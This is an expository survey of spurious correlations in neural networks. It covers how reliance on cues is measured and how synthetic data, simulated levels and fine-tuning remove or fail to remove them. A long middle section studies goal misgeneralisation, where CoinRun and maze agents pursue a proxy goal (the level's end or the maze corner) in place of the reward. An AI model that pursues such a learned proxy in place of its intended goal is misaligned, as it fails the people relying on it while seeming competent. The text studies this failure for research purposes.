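# Removing spurious correlations in neural networks through synthetic training data

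## Spurious cues and how reliance on them is measured

A neural network learns a task from a training procedure that feeds it inputs with the correct answers, such as photographs labeled "cow" or "camel", and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match. The procedure does not specify how the network should reach those answers. If a feature of the input accompanies the correct answer in the training data, the network can rely on that feature, even if it does not predict the answer anywhere else. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the correct answer that holds in the training data but not in general. The feature is the cue, which much of the literature calls a "shortcut" or "spurious feature". A core feature, by contrast, determines the correct answer wherever people use the model.

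One remedy is to use synthetic data, which are training or test examples made with a simulator, a generative model, an editing tool or a set of templates. Researchers can design these examples so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. They have tried this with game-playing agents, robots, photo classifiers, chest X-ray models, detectors of AI-generated images and language models. Whether it works depends partly on how success is measured, since a model can seem free of a cue on one test and still use it on another.

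The standard illustration of a spurious cue is a thought experiment that *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) took from earlier work. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on them fails on cows on a sandy beach because it reduced its training error with "a simple cheat", classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Real classifiers make similar-looking mistakes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), which studies errors on a large standard collection of labelled photographs, describes a picture with a ski mask and the Alps but no skis, which a model classified as "ski". The study attributes up to 15% of leading models' errors on man-made objects to spurious correlations. That figure is rough because the method counts any error in which the wrong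 answer and a right one often appear together in pictures, without checking what the model responded to.

Some spurious correlations exist in the world, and others come from the way people collect data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates the distinction with pictures of birds. Waterbirds really do appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, while a photographer's signature that happens to be on all the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection. Better collection would remove the signature, but even a perfectly fair sample of waterbirds would still show mostly water, which is a good reason to make pictures instead of gathering more of them.

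The survey also notes that which feature is spurious depends on the task. For classifying habitats, the background is the core feature and the bird is the spurious one. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that researchers also use the term loosely. They often call a correlation spurious because of its effect on a model's performance or on some wider goal, and set aside the statistical question of causation.

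### Why ordinary training favours the cue

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training examples. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that nothing in this average refers to the cue, so a network can remove most of its error by using a cue that gives the right answer 95% of the time. This doesn't yet explain why a network would settle for the grass when recognising the animal perfectly would leave no error.

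Networks rely on a spurious cue partly because it is easier to pick up. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated datasets from two hidden numbers, one serving as the core feature and the other as the cue, and increased the cue's amplitude in the input. The core feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the cue matched the label only 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude, networks relied on the cue more than a statistically optimal classifier would have. This excess reliance was greater in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models. The same happened with images in which the two features were the colours of a circle and a square. ResNet-18, a common image network, favoured the larger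 shape even when it was less predictive. In animal photographs, the background usually takes up more of the image than the animal does. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) builds this imbalance into a formal version of the cow and camel problem by making the background signal a hundred times as strong as the animal's.

There is also some theory about the order in which networks learn. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition under which a network picks up the cue faster than the core feature early in training:

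β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the cue and of the core feature, and α is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. At α = 0.95 the bracket equals 0.9, so the cue gets a head start once it is about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. Balancing the data sets α to 0.5, which makes the left side zero, so no cue meets the condition, however strong it is.

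In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyze a small two-layer network through the end of training. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on the core feature, which is whether the first two entries differ, and the network must combine those entries to compute it. The third entry is a cue that the network can use directly. The weight on the cue grows exponentially fast. Once the cue gives the right answer on nearly all the data by a wide margin, those examples produce little further correction, and learning slows while the core feature is still weak. The network ends up with accuracy near 100% where the cue matches the label and near 0% where it doesn't, even though the same amount of data would have been enough to learn the rule without the cue. The proof requires the share of examples where the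 cue is wrong to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the rule but also retains the cue, much as some models retain an old cue after retraining.

### A thousand photographs

Suppose a training set of 1,000 photographs, half cows and half camels, 950 with the usual background and 50 with the other.

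| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 475 | 25 |
| Camels | 25 | 475 |

The 950 examples are cue-aligned, meaning that the cue points to the correct answer, and the 50 are cue-conflicting, meaning that it points to a wrong one. A classifier that uses only the background scores 95% overall, with 100% in the two common groups and 0% in the two rare ones. A classifier that uses only the animal scores 90% in every group, because some animals are far away or half hidden. The second classifier is preferable, but training on the average error favours the first.

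Adding 900 cue-conflicting images, 450 of cows on sand and 450 of camels on grass, brings each of the four groups to 475 images. The background now agrees with the label in only 950 of the 1,900 images, so the background reader's accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing. The animal reader's accuracy stays at 90%.

The number of added images matters. With 400, the background would still indicate the right answer in 950 of 1,400 cases (68%), so it would remain a useful cue alongside the animal. With 1,900, it would indicate the wrong answer in 1,950 of 2,900 cases, so a network could score 67% by reversing the old rule and answering "cow" whenever it found sand. A cue that the model has learned to answer against is a reversed cue. These figures assume that the network can't tell the generated images from the photographs. If it can, it may follow the background on photographs and reverse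 the rule on generated images.

### Where the extra images come from

*Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii et al., 2026) divides the sources of synthetic data into simulators, alterations of real data, and generative models.

A simulator, such as a game engine or a physics engine, is a program that produces scenes or situations from settings the researcher chooses. It gives the tightest control, because the researcher can set background, lighting, camera angle and pose independently of one another. The images also need no manual labelling, because the program placed the objects in them. Researchers have used the game GTA-V to produce street scenes for driving systems. The drawbacks are the labour of building the simulator and the gap between rendered images and photographs, which often requires further adaptation before the network works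 on real pictures.

Editing real examples avoids most of that. One can cut a cow out of its pasture and paste it onto a beach, or swap one word in a sentence, and the rest stays real. Such edits are easy to make, but Nagano and colleagues argue that mixing and masking existing photographs cannot produce an appearance or a setting that none of them contains.

A generative model can produce an image of a cow on a beach at dusk from a text description, and newer models allow fairly precise control over the objects, background and camera position. A prompt still gives less precise control than a simulator's settings, so somebody has to check that the image shows what it should. Generative models can also edit part of a real photograph, so the boundary between sources of training images isn't sharp. Generated images may carry traces of the process that made them. Nagano and colleagues warn that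 a network can learn these traces as new cues, and that adding more images does not necessarily keep improving accuracy. They propose using a record of which pixels belong to the object, which only synthetic data offers, and adding a penalty during training whenever the network's output is sensitive to the other pixels.

### Testing for dependence

The usual test for a classifier, on photographs held back from the same collection, is useless here because those photographs have the same 95-to-5 split. A classifier that relies only on the background still scores 95%. A test has to break the correlation, and it should measure the model's dependence on the cue, which is the degree to which changing the cue alone changes the model's output.

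Researchers most often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and cue on which the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over all (y, a) of P( f(x) = y | class y, cue a )

The classifier that relies on the background gets 0%, and the one that relies on the animal gets 90%. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can also be wide in practice. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to recognise toxic comments. (Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller or more specific dataset.) The classifier was right on 92.6% of comments on average, but only 59.0% in the worst combination of label and demographic group mentioned.

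Worst-group accuracy has drawbacks. Someone must label the cue in every test example. Rare groups are small, so if a test set has 25 photographs of cows on sand, each one changes that group's accuracy by four percentage points. A low score also need not come from reliance on the cue, since cows on beaches may be harder to see. And results generalize poorly from one dataset to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared published worst-group accuracies across datasets and found that the best method on Waterbirds (birds on land and water backgrounds) was second-worst on NICO++, another image dataset.

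A more direct measure starts from counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ in one chosen factor and are otherwise alike: the same cow, once on grass and once on sand. The flip rate is the share of pairs, differing only in the cue, on which the model changes its answer. For n pairs (x, x′),

flip rate = (number of pairs with f(x) ≠ f(x′)) / n

The model that relies on the background changes its prediction on every pair, and the model that relies on the animal changes it on none. This test is a controlled evaluation, which sets one factor to chosen values while holding the others fixed or randomising them. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) ran one on Amazon clothing reviews. They planted an artificial cue by changing "the" to a token like "thexxxxx" in some reviews, so that the spelling was correlated with the score,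 and then switched the spelling in the test reviews. The model changed its predicted score on 1.4% of the test reviews when trained with the better of two penalties, and on at least 2.8% with the other.

A low flip rate does not by itself show that a model has learned the task, because a model that gives the same answer to every input never flips. In another experiment by Veitch and colleagues, too strong a penalty produced such a model, with a worst-group accuracy of zero. The flip rate also misses changes in confidence that don't change the answer, so they reported the average change in predicted probability as well. Finally, the measure depends on the edit changing only the spurious cue. If pasting the cow onto sand also blurs her outline, the flip rate reflects both changes.

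One can instead vary how often the cue agrees with the label in the test data and plot the accuracy. Call that share γ. If a model has accuracy A₁ on cue-aligned and A₀ on cue-conflicting examples, then

accuracy(γ) = γ A₁ + (1 − γ) A₀

and the slope A₁ − A₀ shows how much its success hangs on the cue. The background reader's line climbs from 0% to 100% and the animal reader's is flat at 90%. A reversed cue appears as a line that falls. Veitch and colleagues produced falling lines with models that they had trained on reviews in which the sentiment agreed with the label only 30% of the time. As the agreement in the test data rose, accuracy dropped steeply, and in one of their two settings the model without a penalty did worse than chance at 80% agreement. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for background cues, tests the far end alone by reversing the correlation between training and test.

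In the cow example, the sweep changes only the mix of the four groups, so the intermediate points add no information beyond the two endpoints. A sweep is more informative when it varies how conspicuous the cue is or how strong the correlation was during training, as Hermann and colleagues did, because it can then show the level at which the model starts to rely on the cue.

None of this shows that the model has become more useful. Showing that requires new real data from another source, which is one kind of out-of-distribution test (a test on data drawn differently from the training data, here usually with the spurious correlation broken). But new photographs also differ in camera, breed and weather, so a gain or loss in performance can't be attributed to the cue, and the new collection may well contain the old cue.

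A targeted test and a broader one can give very different results. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. With ordinary training, the model learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. A reweighting method that used no synthetic training data raised its accuracy from about 52% to 65% on HANS, a test set in which shared words are a misleading cue. On SNLI, another collection of human-written pairs, accuracy stayed at 80%. Either the cue matters little on SNLI or SNLI contains the same cue, and the accuracy figures alone don't show which.

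### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues turned the idea behind the flip rate into a definition. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z and all else stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of the cue.

An ordinary dataset does not contain both X(z) and X(z′) for the same example, because each cow was photographed on only one kind of ground. Veitch and colleagues therefore ask what invariance would imply for the observed data, and the answer depends on the direction of causation between label and features.

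In some tasks the label causes the features. For example, a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the text of the review, and an animal's species affects how it looks in a photograph. In these tasks, an invariant model's answers must be independent of the cue within each class, so the share of cows it labels "cow" should be the same on grass as on sand. In other tasks the features cause the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it. Sentiment and helpfulness might be associated only because of a common cause, such as the type of product, since people who review books may be more cheerful and readers of book reviews more generous with votes. In that case, an invariant model's answers must be independent of the cue overall. If the association instead comes from how examples were selected for the dataset, and is purely spurious, the answers must again be independent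 of the cue within each class.

Confusing the within-class condition with the overall one does damage, as the thousand photographs show. A perfect classifier answers "cow" on 95% of the grass pictures and 5% of the sand pictures, because those are the shares that contain cows. It satisfies the within-class condition but badly violates the overall one, so a training penalty based on the overall condition would push it away from the right answers. Veitch and colleagues saw something similar on their review data, where the mismatched penalty made a model more sensitive to changes of sentiment. Balanced data reduce this problem because, when each animal appears equally often on each background, any model that meets the within-class condition also meets the overall one.

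Both conditions are necessary for invariance, but neither is sufficient, because they concern only proportions. Moving two cows to sand could make a model start getting one wrong and the other right, which would change both answers but leave the proportions the same. Real counterfactual pairs reveal such changes, which is a reason to make them where possible, though Veitch and colleagues note that they are hard to obtain for text.

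Invariance isn't always desirable. An enthusiastic reviewer, for example, may write a longer and more detailed review that is more helpful as a result, and a model that ignores every effect of sentiment loses that information. However, Veitch and colleagues prove that if the training data and the new data share a causal structure and differ only in the spurious link, then under some further assumptions the best invariant model for the training data is also the best invariant model for the new data.

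### Suspecting a cue and verifying that a model uses it

A correlation in the data is a reason to suspect that a network relies on it, but the network may have ignored it. Ravuru and Srivastava built a pipeline that treats whether a correlation exists and whether a network uses it as separate questions. In the pipeline, the language model GPT-4o reads MNLI sentence pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. After repairing candidates, removing duplicates and running statistical tests on held-out data, they kept ten of the 625 patterns, each correlated with one of the labels. For instance, negation words in the second sentence correlate with "contradiction".

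The next step screens each pattern on existing data. It takes examples in which the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong, and checks whether the model gives that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same family. But sentence pairs with negation words may differ from other pairs in many ways, and any of those differences could mislead the model. In the last step, GPT-4o therefore rewrites each example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The line of code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the label. The pattern counts as verified if the model's probability for the suspect label then falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. Nine of the ten patterns met this standard on BERT and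 six on RoBERTa, so three patterns that passed screening for both models were verified only on BERT.

The pattern with the strongest statistical link to its label, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a model does not necessarily exploit a strong correlation in its data. That is true in general, but this result is weak evidence for it. The test had only 27 usable pairs and, by their own estimate, about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. Removing the pattern still lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points on average, more than the 6.7 points for a pattern that passed on BERT with 75 pairs. It would be fairer to conclude that the test did not establish whether the models rely on the pattern.

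The extra verification step is better justified in sentiment classification. Words like "terrible" and "superb" correlate strongly with the labels of film reviews, and the statistical filter selected ten such patterns in each of two datasets. Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and verification confirmed none of them. These words express the sentiment that the classifier should detect, and an edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative presumably replaces it with something equally negative.

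A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 properly removed the pattern. But a rewrite can't remove a pattern without changing other parts of the sentence, and when several patterns occur together, the pipeline removes them all. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

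## A game agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin

In a computer game, the program that generates the levels is already a simulator, so researchers can break a spurious correlation by changing one setting. A much-studied case comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to a single coin at the far right. Only reaching the coin earns a reward, and the level ends when the character reaches it, hits an obstacle or uses up 1,000 time steps.

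The level generator turns a seed number into a level. It picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The network receives a small colour picture centred on the character and chooses the next move. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes moves that led to reward more likely without anyone supplying correct answers. A network trained this way is called an agent. The coin is the core feature, and the right-hand end of the level is the cue.

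In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right end. They then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ran past the coin.

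This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than what it was trained to do. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. To say when it is fair to speak of a goal at all, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. In one, the agent acts to maximise some reward function, and in the other it follows a fixed table of reactions to what it observes. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low and, on average over the paths,

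p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

where each side is the probability of the path under one explanation, averaged over the possible reward functions or tables. On a 20-by-20 grid, paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location came out as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. Paths that wandered until they met a memorised route scored 0.07. Langosco and colleagues generated these paths from rules they wrote themselves, and the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, the diagnosis rests on the agents' behaviour.

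### Hitting the coin by accident

An agent that runs right without regard to the coin will still collect it sometimes, because the coin may lie in its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the standard training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, which on its own might suggest that it was heading for the coin more often than not. But a crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got the coin in 55.50%. One can correct for this by asking how much of the room above the baseline the agent filled:

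(0.5913 − 0.5550) / (1 − 0.5550) ≈ 0.08

Even 8% is probably too high. The crude program doesn't avoid monsters or lava, so it dies on levels where a skilled runner would survive long enough to hit the coin by luck. Armstrong and colleagues think this explains the whole difference, and they show the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

A better baseline is an equally skilled agent that cannot see the coin. Langosco and colleagues computed how often a policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its moves) would capture the coin if it treated the coin as invisible. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also hid the coin from an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level, and the agent's reward hardly changed. This controlled evaluation removes the core feature instead of the cue, so if nothing changes, the agent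 was not using the coin.

The two groups' results differ slightly. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than their invisible-coin baseline, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so it may have been weakly attracted to the coin. Shah and colleagues found almost no sign of such an attraction, but they used a different training algorithm and a network with a memory. Each group may therefore be right about its own agents.

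The choice of baseline also affects claims about remedies. Armstrong and colleagues propose a proprietary method, ACE, which compares images from the new levels with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate reward functions. A person picks one, and the agent trains further on it. This agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. They describe its margin over the crude program (16.20 points) as more than four times the standard agent's (3.63 points). If the baseline were instead a skilled runner that ignored the coin and reached, say, 58%, the margins would shrink to 13.7 and 1.1 points and the ratio would rise to twelve. The gain from 59.13% to 71.70% is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

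### How often and how widely to move the coin

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. When the share was just 2%, or 2,000 levels in a set of 100,000, the agents ran past the coin far less often in testing, and larger shares helped further. Not all of the levels with random coins discouraged running to the end, because an agent that does so collects some of those coins by accident. If it collects about half of them, as the crude program did, only about 1% of all training levels penalised running past the coin.

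Two per cent seems very little, given that the background remained a strong cue in the cow and camel example even when 5% of the photographs conflicted with it. The number of attempts may be part of the explanation. Cobbe and colleagues put the length of a well-played level at 50 to 500 time steps, so 200 million steps amount to between 400,000 and 4 million attempts. Two per cent of that is 8,000 to 80,000 attempts with a randomly placed coin.

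In a maze game, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that an agent kept using location as a cue even when it was unreliable. The agent controls a mouse that has to reach a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner in training, the mouse went to that corner in testing, wherever the cheese was. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Larger regions improved performance on fully randomised mazes, but the agent continued to use location until the region was quite large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of these agents, trained with the cheese in a 5-by-5 region. It went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Only one square of that region is the corner, so the cheese must have been elsewhere in most training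 levels.

Shah and colleagues got a better result in CoinRun from a similarly narrow range. They drew the coin's horizontal position from a range that ended at the right-hand end of the level, and varied where the range began. On average over ten training runs, an agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% also collected coins anywhere else in the level. In randomly selected recordings on the companion page *coinrun videos*, the agent trained only on coins at the end reaches the end and stays there until time runs out, while the other agent gets the coin. Positions came in steps of 10%, so if 80%, 90% and 100% were equally likely, even this narrow range put the coin away from the end in about two thirds of the training levels.

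| Experiment | Training levels with the reward away from its usual place | Where it could be | Result in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Up to 2% | Anywhere accessible | Far fewer missed coins |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | About two thirds | Last 20% of the level | Agent collected coins anywhere |
| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | Most | 5-by-5 corner region | Sometimes cheese, sometimes corner |

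The reward an agent loses by following the cue is a more plausible predictor of these results than the frequency or width of the variation, neither of which predicts them by itself. A mouse that goes to the corner region and then turns to the cheese loses a few steps. Langosco and colleagues discounted reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a ten-step detour reduces the reward by about 1%. An agent that runs past a coin 80% of the way through the level and stays at the wall gets no reward.

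The shape of the levels probably matters too. A CoinRun level is roughly a corridor, and the view follows the character. An agent that runs right until it sees a coin and then goes to it will succeed almost wherever the coin lies, whereas an agent heading for a corner of a maze may never pass the cheese. Good test scores in CoinRun do not show that the agent has stopped depending on direction, because the character starts at the left and the coin is hardly ever behind it. A level with the start in the middle and the coin on the left would distinguish an agent that looks for coins from one that runs right and picks up coins on the way.

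In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built simplified mazes for the same game and varied how often the cheese was outside its usual corner and how far from the corner it could be. They mixed ordinary levels, with the cheese in the corner, with levels that had the cheese anywhere. With ordinary training, the mouse reliably went to the cheese once about 10% of the levels were of the second kind. When they confined the cheese in those levels to a region around the corner, ordinary training failed for every size of region.

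In another of their mazes, the cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, and about 1% of cue-breaking levels was enough, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule. The prominence of the cue also affected the result. The mouse's input was a stack of grids, one for each kind of object, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues could make the dish more prominent by repeating its grid. With a single copy, even ordinary training coped fairly well with small shares of cue-breaking levels, but extra copies made it much more likely to fail. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks over-rely on cues that are easy to extract.

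### Why 100,000 different levels did not help

Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun to measure whether agents can handle levels they have never seen, and by that measure training on many different levels works very well. Their better network, trained on 100 levels, solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, it solved about 98% of both, but the coin was at the far right of every level, old or new, in both experiments.

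The levels varied in layout, length and obstacles, but running to the end always led to the coin. Adding another 100,000 levels of the same kind would not have changed that. Langosco and colleagues list variety among the conditions for goal misgeneralisation. An agent trained on only a few levels tends to memorise sequences of moves that fail elsewhere. The variety in CoinRun's levels gave the agent the skill to get through unfamiliar ones, so it reliably reached the end even when the coin was somewhere else.

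Randomising one feature doesn't help with another, either. In a second version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it couldn't rely on location. They then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had always occurred together in training, so the agent had earned the same reward whichever one it followed.

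Training data can also lack variety because episodes are too short. In a grid game by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each apple, loses one when a monster attacks it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present, so shields were worth collecting. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. Adding variety this way requires someone to anticipate which kinds will matter before the system goes into use, which Shah and colleagues consider a core difficulty of the approach.

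### Two different cues in one agent

The CoinRun agent has two parts that share an image-processing network: an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the remaining reward. The critic's estimates are used in training to measure whether a move turned out better than expected. Langosco and colleagues tested the two parts separately and found that they had learned different cues.

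The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. To test the actor, they made the end wall permeable. If the actor followed the critic's estimates, the agent should stop at the wall, where they were highest, or come back to it. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and went through it every time, continuing to the right. The critic had learned to assign a high value to being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

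This test showed that "the end of the level" was at least two cues, the wall and the direction, which both agreed perfectly with the coin in training. Someone who suspected only the wall might generate levels with the coin a short way in front of it, but these would do less to discourage running right than coins scattered over the whole level. The mismatch also means that correcting the critic may not be enough. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could in principle learn the wrong goal even from a critic with accurate estimates.

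### Letting the training procedure choose the levels

All these remedies require someone to suspect the cue and decide how often to break it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to automate the second step, and to some extent the first, by selecting levels on which the agent does much worse than it could. They call this shortfall regret. For a policy π in level θ, where V is the expected reward,

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

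They first show why ordinary training can fail when cue-breaking levels are rare. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the levels breaks the cue. A policy that follows the cue perfectly loses at most 1 on the cue-breaking levels and nothing on the others, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. If training is considered successful whenever it gets within ε of the best, this policy counts as a success when α is no larger than ε. The proof shows only that this outcome is possible.

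The alternative is to minimise regret under the worst possible choice of levels. A program that picks levels to maximise regret will pick the ones where following the cue fails, however rare they are. A policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best reward on any mix of the available levels.

Practical versions only approximate this. They keep a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on those. The simpler version can only reuse levels that the generator has already produced, while ACCEL also makes edited copies. In the corner maze, every regret-based method tested worked when 1% of the levels broke the cue, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When a solver calculated the best possible reward for each level, ACCEL succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

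Most real tasks have no such solver. The practical substitute is the highest reward the agent has ever obtained in that level, which fails if the agent never does well there. This happened in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests and only chests give a reward. Agents trained with few keys and many chests learned to collect too many keys. In the rare levels with many keys and few chests, they seldom got a high reward by chance, so the estimated regret stayed low. ACCEL then did worse than random sampling.

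When Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead selected the levels with the lowest reward, impossible mazes made up about 80% of the store in most settings, and the agent learned nothing from them. An impossible maze has zero regret, because no policy could do better. Longer ordinary training was a partial substitute for regret-based selection. In the dish maze it eventually overcame the cue at a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares 1,500 million steps achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as much computing time per training step, and some of the resulting agents still missed the cheese in particular positions.

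The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels and that the generator can make them. In the main experiments, edits could move walls or the mouse's starting position but could not turn an ordinary level into a cue-breaking one, so when the original mix contained no cue-breaking levels, the selection had none to find. ACCEL succeeded from such a mix only after Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits to move the cheese, so somebody still had to make the cheese's position a setting the program could change.

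## Fine-tuning that leaves the old cue in use

The researchers who moved the coin and the cheese trained their agents on the altered levels from the start. Often, though, people discover the cue only after the network is trained. Fine-tuning the network on a small set of images without the cue takes far less compute than starting again, and the network then usually does well on such images. But Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) found in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that the network may go back to following the cue as soon as the cue reappears.

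They planted cues in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as planes and cats. They drew a box of three by three pixels on 60% to 90% of the training images, in a different position for each class, so a box always indicated the correct class. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the box's colour stood for the first digit of the class number and its position for the second. In a third dataset, Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of a garment, with one type of garment per class. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 47,500 images and then fine-tuned them on 2,500 other images without cues.

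Because a program draws the box, Lubana and colleagues could change the box and the photograph independently in the test images. They made four versions: no box, the right box, a box in a random position, and the right box on a randomly chosen photograph. In the last version, the score is the share of answers that match the box. A network that ignores the box should score the same on the first three and about 10% on the last. These are the results in per cent for CIFAR-10 with boxes on 60% of the training images:

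| Method | No box | Right box | Random box | Random photograph, answer matches box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium steps | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small steps | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

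Ordinary fine-tuning has the highest accuracy in the table on images without a box, at about 76%. Adding a box in a random position cuts that to 24% or less, and when the box and the photograph are unrelated, the model's answer matches the box more than 80% of the time.

Fine-tuning doesn't penalise the network for using the box, because no fine-tuning image has a box that indicates the wrong class. Similarly, the mouse in the mazes lost little by heading for the corner first. The comparison doesn't include a network fine-tuned on images with randomly placed boxes, which would have penalised reliance on them. It therefore tests only cue-free data, and cue-conflicting data might work better.

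### Straight paths between networks

Lubana and colleagues wanted a general way to say that two networks solve a task differently. They assume that a set of independent factors, such as the object's shape and the background, generates each image, and that one can change a single factor and leave the others alone. A network is invariant to factor i if changing it does not raise the average loss (the error that training minimises):

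L(f; D) = average over values α of L(f; D with factor i set to α)

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same factors. This is a looser requirement than the counterfactual invariance of Veitch and colleagues, under which no individual answer may change. The definition is also all-or-nothing. The four accuracies distinguish a network that uses the box a little from one that uses only the box, but the definition treats them the same on that factor because neither is invariant to it.

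The other half of the idea concerns the networks' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the full lists of weights of two networks with the same architecture. The straight path between them is

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ₁ + t θ₂, for t from 0 to 1

so that halfway along, every weight is the average of the two. The path has no barrier if

L(θ(t)) ≤ (1 − t) L(θ₁) + t L(θ₂) for every t.

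If both networks have a loss of 0.1, for example, no mixture of them may have a higher loss. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Lubana and colleagues therefore also looked for paths after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two low-loss networks have no barrier-free straight path between them, even after reordering their neurons, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. A rough intuition is that in two similar networks the matched neurons do the same job, so averaging their weights gives a neuron that still does it. If one neuron responds to a box and its partner to a wing, the average may respond properly to neither. They proved this only for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data.

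Two networks can have different mechanisms and still have a straight path between them, though Lubana and colleagues expect this mainly when the mechanisms are about equally complex. A straight path between the original and the fine-tuned network therefore does not prove that the fine-tuned network still uses the cue.

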